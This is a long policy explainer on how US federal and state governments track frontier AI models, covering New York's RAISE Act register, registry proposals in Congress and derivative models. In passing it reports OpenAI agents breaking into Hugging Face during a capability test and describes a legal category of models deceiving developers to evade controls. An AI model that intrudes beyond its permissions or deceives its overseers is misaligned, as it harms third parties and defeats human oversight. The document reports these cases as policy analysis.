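The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, according to a White House official. The next step was a meeting with companies on 4 August, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report based on Axios. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three companies and Meta had not seen the details of the final version before the meeting.

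The White House planned to give the criteria only to developers and researchers who needed them. More than a month later it had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). New companies that officials have not briefed, which are the ones the government knows least about, would therefore struggle to tell whether their models might be covered.

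Companies don't have to disclose whether they take part, so it isn't clear which ones do. OpenAI says it submitted GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. The White House official said the administration was working with many more companies than the three best-known laboratories, but did not name the companies.

Participation may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Other developers might respond by cooperating early to avoid a similar suspension, or by not showing officials a dangerous model in case they are made to suspend access to it.

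On 29 September, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. They later agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a board-level review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Nobody has a published role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

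ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has promised four outside groups, including the testing organisation METR, access to source code, training data and unfinished versions of its models. In some respects this goes deeper than anything the 2023 order required. But the evaluators are private bodies whose access depends on their agreements with OpenAI, and they have no general duty to tell the government what they find.

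In October, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take serious actions without being told to. The practices include reporting, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, but they too are voluntary.

### Compulsory reports and voluntary access

| | Order 14110 and the draft rule | CAISI agreements | Order 14409 |
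|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a model in | Training compute | The developer's agreement | The developer's offer and the NSA director's designation |
| Main risks covered | Biological and other weapons, hacking, loss of control | Depends on the tests | Cyberattacks |
| Models kept in-house | Yes, above the threshold | If the developer offers them | If the developer offers them |
| When officials learn of a model | Up to six months before training, under the draft rule | Before or after release | Usually shortly before release to partners |
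| What officials get | Written answers and the company's own test results | Access to the model | Access to the model |
| Penalty for staying silent | Fine or prison | None | None |

The voluntary system lets officials learn much more about what a particular model can do than the 2023 order did. Under the order, they had to rely on the company's account of its own tests, and a weak result might only have meant that the testers hadn't tried very hard. Under the voluntary system, the NSA can run its own secret tests, drawing on a good knowledge of how real intrusions work.

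However, reviewing a finished model for a month reveals little about who holds copies of the weights, how well the company guards them or what it plans to train next. The compulsory reports covered all of these, and they applied before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, when they were not serving customers. A review tied to the release date can easily come too late for an incident like that. Quarterly reports would not have prevented it either, but officials would have learned from them in advance which companies were training models at that scale.

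Under a voluntary system, it is also much harder to tell why a developer has submitted nothing. It may have no model that qualifies, or it may prefer not to share one, and both are legal. Under the 2023 order, failing to report a large model was a breach, and officials could use the reports on computing clusters to start looking for undisclosed models. They would still have had trouble finding a developer that hid both its model and its computing cluster.

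The two approaches would work well together, because a short compulsory notice would tell officials which developers to ask for access. Some bills in Congress would go further and require testing before release. For now, no federal rule requires developers to report a model's existence. The nearest American equivalent is New York's register of frontier developers.

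## New York's register of frontier developers

From 1 January 2027, a large developer of frontier AI models may not build, offer or run one in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the state. The rule is section 1428 of the General Business Law, part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). It creates a register that lists companies, not models.

The legislature passed the first version of the Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill put broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity". She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The final version closely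 follows California's law on frontier models, but California has no comparable register of developers.

### Who has to register

The duty depends on the model, the company's revenue and a connection to New York. The amended Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A large model trained only on protein sequences would not qualify because it is not general-purpose. The 2023 federal order had a separate, lower threshold for such models.

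A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A technology group therefore can't avoid the register by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. A company that first earns more than $500 million in 2027 has no duty to register until 2028.

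The Act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, wherever the company has its head office. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a chatbot open to New Yorkers should count. A model that a company keeps for its own staff is also covered if the company develops or operates it partly in the state. A laboratory that trained such a model in Texas and used it only in California would not have to register on account of that model alone. But most companies with this much revenue also sell something in New York that runs on a frontier model, so they would have to register anyway.

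Universities and colleges in New York are exempt when they do academic research, as is Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium.

### What the disclosure statement contains

Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets out four kinds of information that the developer has to give:

- its identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York
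- its major owners
- the names and contact details of three people, the first of whom answers inquiries from the government

The ownership rule is much stricter for private companies. If a developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must list only holders of 50 per cent or more. Many publicly traded companies have no such shareholder, so this part of their statement may be empty.

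The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model changes or the reported information changes materially. It must also pay a share of what the state spends on administering the Act.

The state office that runs the register must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. It isn't clear whether the public will learn who owns them. The section excludes only the contact details, which suggests that the office may publish the rest, but a list of names would meet the requirement. The Act exempts incident reports from New York's freedom of information law and does not mention disclosure statements in that exemption, so a journalist could try requesting one under that law.

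None of the four items concerns a model, so starting another training run changes nothing in the statement. Officials will therefore not learn of a new model from this register, though there is a serious case for regulating companies instead of models. The office could itself require developers to list their models, because section 1428 lets it decide the form of the statement and what else it must contain. The form is behind a login, so outsiders can't tell whether it already requires such a list.

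Section 1428 is worded like a licensing rule, since it forbids frontier work without a current statement. But it gives officials no grounds for rejecting a complete statement and no period in which to review one, so a company that files and pays can continue its work.

### The filings that describe models

Officials learn about models from other documents, some of which smaller frontier developers owe as well.

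| Document | Who owes it | When | What it covers | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | Large developers | Before frontier work in New York, then at least every two years | The company and its owners | A list of filers |
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | Permanently online, with a yearly review | The company's general method for handling catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | By the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model | One model's release date, languages, types of output, uses and restrictions | Yes |
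| Summary of risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule | Catastrophic risks from models the company uses itself | No |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | What happened, and whether internal use was involved | No |

The transparency report is the closest thing to an entry in a model registry. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. But the developer publishes the report on its own website and doesn't have to disclose the model's training compute, parameter count or training data. The developer can also redact trade secrets if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years. To compile a list of models, officials would have to check each registered company's website.

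The quarterly summaries matter more for undisclosed models, because the state should learn something about them in confidence. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* concludes that the Act won't close the gap on unreleased models, which is fair as far as the public is concerned. How much the state learns will depend on the company, because the Act requires a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use but not a list of the models involved. A company can't skip the assessment, though, because it has to follow its own framework, which must describe how it assesses internal use.

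Incident reports are likely to be rare. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

1. theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
4. a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

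Only the fourth definition can apply before anyone has been harmed. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so this law would have required OpenAI to report the break-in only if the agents had deceived the company in the way that definition describes. Even if someone stole the weights of the world's best model, the developer would have to report the theft only if somebody was injured as a result. The European Commission's guidelines count such a theft as a serious incident in itself.

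### What it costs not to register

A developer that fails to file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day. Over a year that comes to $365,000. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the share of annual revenue is

$$\frac{365{,}000}{500{,}000{,}000} = 0.00073 = 0.073\%$$

New York's penalty is about 0.002 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The EU can fine a company with revenue of 500 million euros up to 15 million euros for failing to notify it of a model, which is roughly forty times New York's penalty before converting the currencies.

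The office must give notice and hold a hearing before it imposes the penalty, and it can also collect the administrative charges the company should have paid. This removes one reason to stay away. Suppose the office costs $4 million a year and eight companies share the bill equally. Each pays $500,000, which is more than a year of daily penalties, so without the second rule a ninth company would save money by not registering. The registered companies also have a small reason to report it, because a ninth payer would cut each of their bills by about $55,000. (These figures are only an illustration. The Act requires "pro rata shares" but doesn't say how to calculate them.)

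The larger penalties are in section 1427, under which the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They apply when a large frontier developer

- fails to publish or transmit a document the Act requires
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its framework
- fails to report an incident
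- breaks its own framework

Whether a missing disclosure statement counts as failing to "transmit" a document is arguable. The Act refers to filing the statement and transmitting the quarterly summaries, which suggests that the two differ. But the daily penalty comes "in addition to any other penalty", and a company that files through a portal has surely transmitted something. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* treats the two penalties as distinct but doesn't settle whether they can overlap. If they can, a first failure to register could cost up to $1 million on top of the daily amount.

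Neither penalty clause covers frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less. They have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the Act sets no fine if they don't.

A large company may worry more about the prohibition itself than about the penalty of $1,000 a day. New York's Executive Law separately allows the Attorney General to ask a court to stop a business from persistently breaking the law, and the RAISE Act leaves other remedies in place. An order to switch off a chatbot in New York would cost the company far more than the penalty, but no court has yet considered whether a missing form would justify such an order.

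### The portal and the people behind it

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is responsible for the register. It is a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. In September 2026 the governor named DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to the radio station WRFA. Staff from elsewhere in the department were already working on the law.

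DIGIT opened its online portal on 10 November. Under its guidance, large developers must register by 1 January and submit each summary of internal risk within 30 days of the end of the calendar quarter. If the first quarter covered is January to March 2027, the first summaries will be due by the end of April. Developers must also warn the police or another safety agency within 24 hours when lives are at immediate risk, and the guidance confirms that this warning does not replace the 72-hour report to the state (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026).

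No registrations have become public. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reported on 12 November that the governor's announcement named no company. The Paypers reported that a spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register.

On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead her office's work on the Act. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that the unit was still looking for lawyers at the end of November. Two months earlier, James's office had asked people who work in the industry to report dangerous and possibly illegal activity.

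Such reports are probably the state's best chance of learning about a model that a company has hidden. The register itself helps little, because most companies that earn over $500 million and train models of this size are already well known, and the state could have written to them without a new law. It is harder to identify a private company whose revenue outsiders don't know, or a firm that has passed 10^26 operations without announcing it. These companies decide for themselves whether they qualify, and neither the statement nor the transparency report has to include the figures DIGIT would need to check.

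### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same thresholds as New York's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The main differences are that SB 53 allows 15 days to report an incident, includes whistleblower protections and has no equivalent of New York's section 1428.

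Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits of whether developers comply. An auditor who can see a company's records might find a model that the company has told nobody about, which reading its disclosure statement would not reveal.

New York may pass the incident reports and risk summaries it receives to other governments. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending them to other states through a secure system that financial regulators already use.

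### The threat of federal pre-emption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. The technology industry wants Congress to replace the state rules with a single national standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the administration has since tried other ways to limit them.

Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed eight days before Hochul first signed the RAISE Act, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that such laws give way where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. An executive order is not a statute. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither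 the president nor the commission can set state laws aside, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The conflict argument looks especially weak against a register of companies, because no federal rule covers the registration of frontier developers.

However, legal pressure can lead a state to weaken its law even without a court ruling. After xAI and the Justice Department sued Colorado over its AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had decided the case.

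The Act includes a provision to address the complaint about conflicting rules. DIGIT can recognise a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as the state's, and a developer can then follow the federal rule and send New York a copy of each report. This applies only to incident reporting, so companies would still have to register. Hochul has said she is looking for ways to build on the Act and has mentioned an AI "kill switch" as one safeguard, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

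The more serious threat is an act of Congress. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, covers developers that train models above 10^26 operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those words cover most of the RAISE Act's subject matter, although a court might decide that duties already in force are not "new". Section 1428 has a better chance of surviving than the rest, because a list of owners and telephone numbers contains no information about risk.

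On 19 November one of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed replacing the ban with a federal minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. She has not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Those majorities are short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so either version of the bill would probably need Trump's signature. The new members take their seats on 3 January 2027, two days after registration becomes compulsory in New York.

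## Proposals for a national US model registry

No American law yet creates an official list of models, though New York will list companies. In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) made the best-known argument that governments should set one up. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who had advised OpenAI since 2018, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher.

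They complained that officials knew only what AI companies had chosen to disclose. They wanted developers to register any model near or slightly above GPT-4's level and confidentially describe its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Companies would keep the model and the data. The Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry, and the three thought existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might be enough to start it.

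Hadfield and colleagues also wanted to make it illegal to deploy an unregistered model, and illegal for any company, individual or government body to use its services. They expected most developers to comply, so the police could look more closely at those who refused. The police could do this only if they knew the model existed.

### Which models would qualify

Hadfield also co-wrote the much more detailed 2024 design by McKernon and colleagues. It would cover any model that passed at least one of three general thresholds (10^26 operations, 10^14 tokens or 10^12 active parameters). These were examples, chosen to exclude every model deployed before 2024 and include the next generation.

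The second and third thresholds catch models that the compute threshold misses. Suppose a developer trains a fairly small model, with 10 billion parameters, on 10^14 tokens:

$$6 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{14} = 6 \times 10^{24}$$

That is 6 per cent of the compute threshold, but the developer would have to register the model because of the data. Training a model with 10^12 active parameters on 10^13 tokens would take 6 × 10^25 operations, also below the compute threshold, but the developer would have to register it because of its size.

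The lower threshold of 10^23 operations is harder to apply. It covers models trained mainly on data about nuclear, chemical or biological hazards, cyberattacks or self-replication, and also any model shown to make work in one of these fields easier for beginners. Few models met the second condition in 2024, but many ordinary chatbots can now help a beginner attack a computer system, and training a model with a billion parameters can take 10^23 operations. Read literally, the clause could cover hundreds of models and make the three higher thresholds almost irrelevant. Legislators would need to specify how much help counts and who has to demonstrate it.

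Developers would register just before public release. They would need a legally recognised entity to do so, and the entry would cover the following.

| Subject | What the developer would file | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Legal and trade names, registration number, address, emergency contact | Ownership and major clients, which are optional extras |
| Size | Total and active parameters, the total to within 10 per cent | – |
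| Training compute | All operations, including fine-tuning, to within 10 per cent | – |
| Training data | Number of tokens to within 5 per cent, and types such as text, images or genetic data | Sources and copyright status |
| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers, main innovations | Anything that would let a rival copy it |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity and the name of any cloud provider | Locations and detailed equipment lists |
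| Security | How it protects the weights, training data and code | – |
| Tests | Methods and results of the tests it has run | Tests it has not run, since none is compulsory |
| Use | Purpose, access to weights and code, monitoring after release | – |

This is far more information than the European Commission gets in a notification. Officials could also check the figures against each other, because training compute can be estimated from the number of parameters and tokens. But unlike Chinese officials, they would not get access to a working model or an account of where the training data came from. The quality of the capability information would depend on the developer's own tests.

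### Families, reviews and the public lookup

Developers could group similar models into a family to avoid filing everything again for each release. The family's entry would describe its most capable member on each measure. A new version would need a complete entry if it exceeded the previous best by, for example, 20 per cent in size, training compute, data or a dangerous capability. For smaller changes, the developer would report only the new version's name. A family would expire after a set period, which the paper gives as three years in one place and two in another. China's public list, by contrast, usually omits new versions.

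The 20 per cent rule has a loophole. If each release uses 19 per cent more compute than the one before, four releases double the total:

$$1.19^4 \approx 2.01$$

None of the four would need a complete entry. Measuring from the last version with a complete entry would close the loophole. Without that change, the design relies on a twice-yearly review in which the developer confirms or corrects its filings. McKernon and colleagues rejected quarterly reviews, which the Commerce Department was then proposing, because they thought these would be a constant burden and add little.

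A harder case is a model that improves a lot with little extra training, for example because its developer has taught it to reason for longer. Its size and training compute would hardly change, so only a capability test would show the improvement.

Developers might also put every model into one family to save work. To discourage this, every model in a family would have to meet the strictest requirement that applied to any of them. A company with one dangerous model would then have a reason to register it separately.

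Almost everything in the registry would be confidential, but the public could look up whether a developer had registered a model. Each model would have a unique identifier, and developers would get a digital certificate and a logo to display, much like the padlock that browsers show for a secure website.

### Making customers check

McKernon and colleagues would rely mainly on business customers, who would have to use the lookup to check that a model above the thresholds was registered before using it. Fines on developers, either daily or based on turnover, would be secondary. The paper compares this check with banks' duty to identify their customers and pharmacies' duty to verify that a doctor has a licence. The advantage is that thousands of purchasing departments would do work that a small government office could not. Businesses would have 6 to 12 months after the registry opened to learn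 the rules.

A fine for using unregistered models should work very well for a sale such as a phone maker buying a model for its voice assistant. The phone maker would ask each supplier for a registration number, look it up and write a guarantee into the contract. If the fine were 1 per cent of turnover (the paper suggests only "a substantial percentage" for large companies), a phone maker with sales of $100 billion would risk $1 billion, probably far more than it could save by choosing a cheaper, unregistered supplier. The supplier would lose one of the largest contracts in the industry.

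The check is weaker if the supplier claims that its model is too small to need registration. If the model runs on the phone, the phone maker has the file and can count the parameters, but it can't tell from the file how much data or compute went into training. If the supplier runs the model on its own servers, the phone maker can't count the parameters either and has to trust the supplier's guarantee. The proposal doesn't settle whether an honest customer would be fined if that guarantee was false. A sensible law would excuse a customer that had asked for evidence and kept it.

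A person who downloads the weights of a large unregistered model and runs them at home can search the registry for the model, but finding no entry doesn't tell her whether the developer broke the law or had no duty to register. She has no contract and makes no payment that officials could trace. The rule that Hadfield and colleagues proposed covers individuals, but it forbids people to "deploy or use the services of" an unregistered model, and it isn't clear that running a file privately counts as either. McKernon and colleagues also mention fines for individuals, but admit that prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot would be a poor use of resources.

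Punishing someone who downloaded a model's weights would be hard to justify, since she may have no way of finding out how the developer trained the model. If she sold access to it, her business customers would have to check, and the rule would again have some effect. For downloaded weights, the government's best chance is to reach the developer before release.

### What Congress has proposed

None of the main proposals before Congress in late 2026 seems to include a model registry. The closest proposal was an outline that Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) published in September 2023. It would have required developers of advanced general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body as part of a licensing system.

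Their later bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, would require testing instead. Anyone developing a system with more than 10^26 training operations would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and hand over the code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, a thousand times New York's daily penalty. But the bill sets no minimum test result, so a developer that cooperated could release a model that performed badly. It also has no procedure for developers to identify themselves, although the duty can begin when a company takes steps to start a training run. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In June 2026 the bill was still in the committee that received it on introduction, according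 to *S. 2938* on the tracker LegisLetter.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, relies on published reports and audits. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office, a frontier developer would publish a report on each new model by the time of release. Developers with revenue above $500 million would also hire auditors, and the government would license the auditors, not the models. Under one section, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would design a template for a model's name, developer, release date and similar details. The template would be much like a registry form, but the summary doesn't mention a registry.

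The draft would also place no duties on most companies that merely use AI, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The registry proposals, by contrast, would have those companies do much of the enforcement.

Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) that the FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone bill drawn from this draft. The bill adds a power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

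Other members of Congress want the government to have the power to stop models, whether or not it keeps a registry of them. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models.

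The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further and would restrict systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process was running, with prison terms of up to 20 years, Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed the most complete licensing plan. Every AI company would need a federal charter, renewable every ten years, and high-risk systems would need separate approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

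Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it includes a register of the outside evaluators who would review developers, rather than of models. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge.

| Proposal | What it would create | Who or what it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
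| Hawley–Blumenthal outline (2023) | Licence with registration | Advanced general-purpose and high-risk models | Never a bill in this form |
| S. 2938 | Testing duty | Systems above 10^26 operations | In committee at the last check, in June |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Incident reports, audits, emergency orders | Developers training above 10^26 operations | Introduced, under revision |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Shutdown power and incident reports | Systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned $500 million in a year | In committee |
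| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | Pause until federal review, then a permanent ban on superintelligence | Systems above 10^25 operations for the pause | In committee |
| National AI Charter Act | Company licence and approval of high-risk systems | AI companies, not yet defined | Framework only |
| Anthropic's draft | Testing duty, reports, register of evaluators | Developers of very large models with high AI revenue or research spending | Private draft |

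Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors must start again. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports that Obernolte hopes to get the summer bill through the House before then. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead with a revised version without Obernolte. On 19 November three other House members published an outline of another bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A registry could still be added to one of these bills, but supporters of a registry have not yet found a sponsor.

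### Does registration lead to licensing?

Opponents of registration often expect it to grow into heavier regulation. The blog Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) predicts that the duty to supply information in S. 2938, which carries a penalty, would be "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort".

McKernon and colleagues reply that their registry isn't meant as a "foot in the door", but they also list what it would make possible, including licences, compulsory off switches and limits on who may use a model. Hadfield and colleagues call registration a "foundational step" wherever policymakers want licensing. The critics are therefore right about where some supporters want registration to lead. The better reply is that Congress would have to vote for each of these steps, and that officials with a list of models could aim any new rule at fewer companies.

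A more immediate problem is that the 2023 proposal would let officials ban a model by removing it from the registry. Removal is one of the penalties for deceptive filing, and nobody could use an unregistered model. This is much the same as letting officials revoke a licence. Congress could limit this power by requiring officials to accept every complete entry, listing the few grounds for removal and letting developers appeal to a court before a removal takes effect.

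### Stolen filings and old thresholds

A registry would put information about every leading American model in one place, making it an obvious target for foreign spies. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 theft of 22.1 million records from the US government's personnel office, and a break-in by three pacifists, one of them a nun, at a site holding 100 tons of enriched uranium. To reduce the risk, they propose collecting less information. The registry would hold no model weights, data-centre addresses or descriptions detailed enough to copy a model from.

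One suggested item, a summary of each developer's red-team tests, doesn't fit this approach because it would include successful attempts to get past a model's safeguards. A collection of methods that work against every major model would be more useful to a criminal than parameter counts. Officials could ask for only the test results in the registry and read the methods at the company's office.

The thresholds would also need regular revision. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. About 27 months passed between their paper and the end of 2026. With a halving time of nine months, the training that once took 10^26 operations would now take

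$$\frac{10^{26}}{2^{27/9}} = \frac{10^{26}}{8} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{25}$$

A developer could then use an eighth of the compute to match a model that the registry was designed to cover. This estimate is based on past progress and may not hold, but even much slower progress would make a fixed threshold obsolete within a few years.

McKernon and colleagues would keep adjusting the thresholds and switch to capability tests once these are good enough, so the procedure for changing the thresholds matters as much as their starting value. Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to enact a resolution approving it. This requirement would protect developers from a sudden expansion of the law, but it would probably also keep the threshold at 10^26 for years.

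### Companies or models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the difficulty with thresholds is a reason to regulate large developers rather than individual models. The law could cover companies whose annual spending on AI research and development exceeds a set amount, such as $1 billion.

They argue, partly on practical grounds, that a spending threshold avoids the weaknesses of a training-compute threshold and covers the few companies at the frontier while sparing universities and start-ups. They also argue that many risks come from how a company works. A laboratory may guard its research secrets badly, or use several unreleased models together to build the next one, and neither problem fits in a registry entry for a single finished model.

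Several proposals in Congress already partly take this approach. The Great American AI Act draft reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue, as New York does. Anthropic's version would also cover developers of very large models that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, which would include a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell.

A list of companies would also make the phone maker's task easier, because the phone maker knows who its supplier is even if it can't tell how the supplier trained the model. But a supplier below the spending threshold would be exempt however capable its model was, and DeepSeek has shown that a developer can come close to the frontier with fairly modest training runs. Research spending is also harder for outsiders to check than revenue, because private companies rarely publish it and can dispute which costs count as AI spending.

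A list of companies would not tell officials which models exist, which is what Hadfield and colleagues wanted to know. Congress could combine the two approaches by using spending to decide who has to register and then requiring each registered company to list its models, including those it keeps for its own staff. Officials would no longer need a compute threshold to decide whether a large developer's model counted, but they would still need one, or a capability test, for developers too small to be on the list.

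## Fine-tuned and derivative models

A register could list every model that developers make and still omit the versions other people make from them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it and publish the result under a new name, so the public may be using hundreds of versions of a model that has one entry in the register.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) treats a model as derived if its maker took another model's weights and trained them further, merged them with other weights or compressed them. Reusing only the architecture or code doesn't count. Regulators also have to consider distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an older model's answers, because the new model can acquire abilities from the older one without using its weights.

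### How many derivatives there are

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. They downloaded the site's list of models with their tags, then fetched each model's description page. They built family trees by linking each model to any parent model its uploader had named in the tags.

IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Only 18 were made directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 descended from two of those. A regulator that looked only at models made directly from Granite would have missed most of its descendants.

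Some families are much larger. The study found 191,072 fine-tuning links and about 120 million pairs of "siblings", meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent. A parent with *n* children has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such pairs, or (*n* − 1)/2 for each link. The average over all links is

$$\frac{119{,}795{,}843}{191{,}072} \approx 627$$

so at least one parent must have about 1,250 direct fine-tunes or more, before counting compressed copies or later generations.

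These figures are too low, because they depend on uploaders naming the parent model and leave out models that people modify in private. Derivatives are also less well documented than their parents. A derivative's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives have a description that includes the words "automatically generated" or similar. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 links between parents and derivatives and found that the licence changed in 15 per cent of them, often from a restrictive one to a permissive one. The conditions that a base developer attaches to its model therefore don't reliably reach the people who use its derivatives.

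A handful of companies develop the base models for most families of derivatives, so a rule for base-model developers would reach most of those families. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models were the source of 69 per cent of new derivatives by February 2026.

### The EU's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a relative figure because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model.

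The modifier often doesn't know how much compute the original took. If it can't estimate the figure either, it has to use a third of the relevant legal threshold:

- for a model with systemic risk, a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24
- for any other general-purpose model, a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22

This fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. If the original model took 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a modifier that knows this can use up to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP before it becomes a provider, ten times as much as one that doesn't. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask how much compute the original took.

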